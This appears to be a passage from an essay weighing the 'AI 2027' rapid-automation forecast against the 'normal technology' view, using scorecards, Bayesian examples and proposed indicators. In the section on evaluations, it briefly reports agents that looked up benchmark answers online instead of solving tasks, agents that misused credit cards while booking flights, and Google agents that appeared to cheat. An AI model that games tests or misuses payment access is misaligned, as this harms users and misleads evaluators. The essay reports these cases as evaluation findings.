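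Strong evidence doesn't always produce agreement. After a result eight times as likely under the rapid view as under the normal-technology view, someone who had given the rapid view a 10% chance would give it 47%, while someone who had started at 90% would give it 99%.

The figures also assume that we know the result for certain. Suppose an evaluator looks for a dramatic speed-up in AI research, which has a 40% chance of happening on the rapid view and 5% on the normal view. The evaluator reports a speed-up 90% of the time when it is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. A positive report then has a probability of 54% on the rapid view and 33% on the normal view. Someone who started at even odds should move to 62% in favour of the rapid view, compared with 89% if the speed-up were certain. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before should be discounted in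 the same way, because the scores behind it came mainly from tasks with clear answers.

### How has *AI 2027* done?

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it described. A score of 50% means that events are moving half as fast as described. In February 2026, they put the overall pace for the measurable predictions at about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they preferred to average by category.

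| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the top American company | 0 to 2 months |
| Agents that impress in demonstrations but fail often and struggle to attract users | Broadly correct |
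| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The best score on the coding benchmark was 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. Revenue, which depends on people finding the models worth paying for, exceeded the prediction.

The speed-up of AI research, the most important quantity in the scenario, advanced at only about 17% of the predicted pace. That figure exaggerates the miss because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so the whole predicted line started too high. For example, suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 10% to 30% over ten months, but it actually rises from zero to 15%. The scenario reached 15% after two and a half months, so the measured pace is 25%, even though the actual gain was three quarters of the predicted one.

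By August the score had improved, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of events at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The group had also dropped some old predictions, including the 2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from what it chose to count. The update names public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error, because the survey the group used to track it showed no increase, though the group wonders whether it picked the wrong survey. The group also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of the security the scenario had given OpenBrain by then.

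The research speed-up then went from far behind schedule to ahead of it. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's increase from a pace of 1 to 1.9, which implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Using only the multipliers printed in the scenario, Anthropic was roughly on schedule. Either result would have surprised the forecasters, because three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

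An event can surprise both camps and still favour one of them. If the normal view had given the same event a 1% chance, the likelihood ratio would be about 4. But a jump from 17% of the predicted pace to five months ahead within nine months should also lower confidence in the measurements. Some of the jump comes from a change of method, because the February score was the group's own guess, whereas METR worked from company data.

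Most of the successes of *AI 2027* provide little evidence about which view is right, because its account of 2025 and 2026 mainly extended trends that Narayanan and Kapoor also expected to continue. Only *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will turn a steady rise into an explosion. The research speed-up is the only item on the scorecard that tests whether that process has started.

Forecasters outside the two camps have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their error was slight. Todd suggests that what company leaders predicted within six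 months tended to happen in six to 18, and admits underestimating progress too.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Using the benchmark to predict commercial demand would therefore have misled them, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness.

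### How has the normal technology view done?

Proponents of the normal technology view have made fewer predictions with dates, so there is less to check. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which more intelligence can't remove. If trained teams are already close to the limit of accuracy, AI can't do much better.

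In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found superforecasters still ahead of the best language models. At the rate of improvement it measured, the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not pull clearly ahead, so a tie would not refute them.

In a fair test, AI systems and trained teams would answer the same forecasting questions before anyone knew the answers, and researchers would decide in advance what counts as a meaningful lead. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If AI's score were better by 0.01 on average, and the gap between the two scores typically varied by 0.1 from one question to the next, it would take nearly 400 independent questions to tell that lead from luck. One year's elections are too few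 and too closely linked to provide that many.

The forecast that AI would have few chances to outperform people by a wide margin looks weaker after AI's results in mathematics in 2026. The evidence from software engineering fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Narayanan recalls that a year earlier, many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point and still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, but it isn't clear how much better off the users are. This is good evidence that automating the most visible task in a job doesn't automate the job, though it covers only about a year and one profession.

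### Did the mathematics of 2026 break the joint forecast?

Both camps forecast in their joint statement that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". AI has since helped solve many well-known open problems in mathematics. Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "independently" and "science" mean, and the signatories did not define either term.

If science includes mathematics and finding a new proof counts as discovery, the forecast failed more than two years early. Under a stricter reading, the system would have to choose a worthwhile question, design a way to answer it and recognise when the answer is wrong. The famous problems had an agreed test of success, but the agents that attempted whole research projects without one produced papers that reviewers rejected. I would therefore say the forecast has failed in mathematics but not yet in the experimental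 sciences.

The failed forecast about mathematics favours the rapid view a little, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had agreed to it "only barely". Suppose, again for illustration, that they gave discoveries of this kind before 2029 a 30% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave them 10%. That ratio of 3 would raise a 50% probability of the rapid view to 75%.

Another part of the statement in Asterisk now looks wrong, though this has attracted less notice. The signatories expected that AI would mostly be a tool until strong AGI arrived and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". By May 2026 Narayanan and his colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that agents could do certain kinds of work for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck. Both camps misjudged this. The agents' progress weakens the assumption that long autonomous work would come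 only with strong AGI, because the same agents still do poor work where nobody can check the result automatically.

### Indicators that would tell the views apart

An indicator is useful if the two views predict different values for it before strong AGI exists. The table lists seven such indicators. Some have no good public measurement yet, so the fourth column gives the nearest available figure.

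| Indicator | Rapid automation view expects | Normal technology view expects | Latest value | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a capability to routine use in a regulated sector | Shrinks sharply as models improve | Stays at many years, whatever the models can do | 11 years from the first road tests to Waymo's open driverless service; 3 years for Epic's revised sepsis tool to reach 731 hospitals | Regulators' permits and approvals; hospital records |
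| Share of integration work that agents do | Most of it within a few years | A minority, because people must consent and reorganise | No direct figure; job advertisements for forward deployed engineers rose from 643 to 5,330 in the year to April 2026 | Engineer-months per completed deployment |
| Output per worker at AI-founded firms against established ones | Several times higher, with established firms losing customers | Higher mainly in markets with few licences | No reliable comparison; all 15 businesses that Andon Labs gave to agents in November 2026 lost money | Company accounts, after subtracting what firms pay suppliers |
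| Performance on open-ended tasks | Soon follows performance on checkable tasks | Lags for a long time | Reviewers rejected both agent-written papers; no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees | CRUX, Epoch AI and METR |
| Productivity growth across the economy | Modest, then far above any past rate | A slow rise, perhaps after a dip | Signs of gains "debatable and not large" in November 2026 | National accounts |
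| Jobs lost in exposed occupations | Few at first, then most within years | Tasks change faster than jobs disappear | In winter 2025–26, 2.0% of firms linked AI to a fall in staff and 2.3% to a rise | Census Bureau surveys; employment by occupation |
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Keeps accelerating | Rises, then meets new bottlenecks | About 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Outside evaluators with access to company data |

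The indicators early in the chain, such as performance on open-ended tasks and the amount of integration work, should change first. Improvement there would not prove that organisations will change quickly, but the rapid view is very unlikely to be right without it. If the human work needed per deployment halved every year without worse results, the argument that people must do most of the reorganising would be much weaker.

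In regulated sectors, the measured delay in adopting AI can vary by years depending on the starting date, which for medical chatbots could be the first model that passed a medical exam or the first that was dependable enough for a hospital. Widespread use doesn't show that a system works either, since hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis tool before anyone had shown that it worked. A better measure would start when a trial shows that a system is good enough and stop when a typical clinic uses it every day.

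National productivity figures could confirm the rapid view quickly, but confirming the normal view would take much longer. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. If other causes make annual growth vary by about one point, it would take nearly 18 years of data to distinguish a gain that small from chance. An extra five points a year would be obvious almost at once.

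Job figures have a similar weakness, and firms can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A fairer test would compare occupations exposed to AI with similar ones that are less exposed, and count hiring as well as dismissals. The strongest evidence for rapid automation would be heavy job losses across many exposed occupations while output in those fields rose. Losses in a single occupation would be weaker evidence, because earlier technologies often brought them too.

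### Who is collecting the evidence?

The joint statement called for metrics that could distinguish the two futures in advance, and its signatories said they were working on some together. Meanwhile, the *AI 2027* team publishes a forecasting model that anyone can adjust, and revises its predicted dates as new measurements arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have focused on finding out what agents can actually do.

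One of their projects is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under the same conditions and records what each run costs. The 2025 paper that introduced it, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, covered 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Making models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most comparisons. The team also used AI to read the logs and found problems that an accuracy score alone would have hidden: some agents looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

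A leaderboard still relies on tasks with known answers. CRUX, another project by Kapoor and colleagues, runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy real task and people study how it went. The rejected research papers came from CRUX. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models. The new organisation STABL will run them as part of its work on recursive self-improvement, and also plans to measure AI's benefits, harms and effects on labour markets.

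A Google demonstration in May 2026 shows why Narayanan and his colleagues want independent evaluators to run such tests. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan and his colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and Google then added safeguards and ran the task again. Google did not define what counted as human help, or check whether the agents had copied any of the many student-built operating systems on the internet. It also did not release the code or the logs.

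A success can lose its value as evidence when information about earlier attempts is missing. An agent that manages a task 90% of the time is 4.5 times as likely to succeed on a single try as one that manages it 20% of the time. If a company makes ten attempts and publishes the best, the weaker agent succeeds at least once in 89% of cases and the stronger one almost always, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. Narayanan and his colleagues still gave Google credit for publishing the exact cost and for adding to the evidence that agents can work for a long time.

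Experiments are also getting harder to run, and can miss the largest gains, because people have come to depend on AI. The August update by Lifland and colleagues cites a METR study that found that programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this range was too low because the programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

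### Would bets help?

A bet requires each side to name a date and a result, and the loser gives something up. *AI 2027* has a page for bets and bounties, and it announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A prize for a rival scenario is also useful, because the normal technology view has never had a dated scenario that others could check.

Ordinary bets don't suit people who expect superintelligence, because their winnings may be worthless if they turn out to be right. The sceptic can solve this by paying first, so the believer can use the money before the bet is settled. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $100 today, and the believer pays back a larger sum in five years if strong AGI hasn't arrived. If the believer gives strong AGI a 50% chance and the sceptic 5%, any repayment between about $105 and $200 looks profitable to both, leaving interest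 aside.

The terms of a bet are harder to settle than the price. The two camps share a definition of strong AGI, but they could argue for years over whether a system can do "virtually everything people can do". They would do better to bet on something in the table, such as whether reviewers at a leading conference accept an agent's paper without knowing who wrote it.

### What would change each side's mind?

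Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI within the next decade would refute their view, and that recursive self-improvement would give them reason to doubt it.

They have also said what would not persuade them. Narayanan predicts that automating even 100% of the tasks in most office jobs would cause no abrupt change. He thinks people too readily assume that each step guarantees the next as they reason from delegating tasks to automating them, and then to faster progress, self-improvement and an explosion. He also warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, for instance because everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. He would therefore treat a rise in the number of papers or experiments as weak evidence that science was speeding up.

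Under these conditions, a company could hand over all its well-defined research work to AI, and Narayanan would still not count this against his view. The next event he would count is close to the outcome in dispute. He and Kapoor could make the view easier to test by saying how much faster a company would have to progress, and for how long, before they accepted that the remaining human work was no longer a serious bottleneck.

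The *AI 2027* forecasters use a set procedure to revise their dates. They compare the pace of events with the scenario, adjust the dates to match, and check the result against trends in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed reasons the dates might still be too early, including a shortage of good training data. Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that poor judgement and unreliable goals in AI systems would hold back full automation of coding even as their technical skill improved.

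How much a few years without fully automated coding would support the normal view depends on which forecast that view is compared with. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that AI would have fully automated coding by April 2030 if developers went as fast as they could. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070. Suppose the normal view, which is compatible with automated coding, implies an 80% chance that it won't have arrived by April 2030. If it hadn't, someone who had thought the normal view and Kokotajlo's forecast equally likely would then give the normal view an 89% chance. Someone who had started with even odds between the normal view and Lifland's forecast would give it only about 62%.

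In November, Lifland and colleagues all moved to expecting a fully automated researcher in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts make their view much easier to test. If developers don't deliberately slow down and nothing like this has happened by the end of 2028, the group will have made a larger error than any on its scorecard so far.

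One of the methods behind the new dates extends the lines on a chart from Anthropic that shows how much of its research work AI does at several levels of automation. This gives a date of late 2027 for a fully automated researcher. Narayanan was responding to the same chart when he warned about steps that don't follow from one another. He noted that the highest level, full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. The two camps disagree about what the chart measures, so adding more points to it won't settle the dispute. An independent test of whether Anthropic's products or discoveries improve in step with the lines might settle it.

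### The decisive evidence may come late

The arrival of strong AGI would settle the dispute, but by then it would be too late to prepare. Its continued absence would settle the dispute only slowly. If the chance of an unmistakable transformation in any one year is 20% under the rapid view and 1% under the normal view, someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely would put the rapid view at 45% after one year without a transformation and at 35% after three. Someone who waits for certainty could wait for more than a decade.

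Evidence from inside the companies would come sooner, but it has also been late and incomplete. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's report and the policy's wording. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and had not seen the redacted material.

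An earlier warning line raises the same difficulty. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed it, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. This outside judgement came 16 weeks after the date it referred to. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research tenfold in June 2027 and a newer AI speeds it up fiftyfold by September, so a 16-week delay would span the most dangerous part of the story. The same delay would hardly matter if AI progressed more slowly.

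Outsiders will also see less of the evidence than the companies do, because METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of what supports them.
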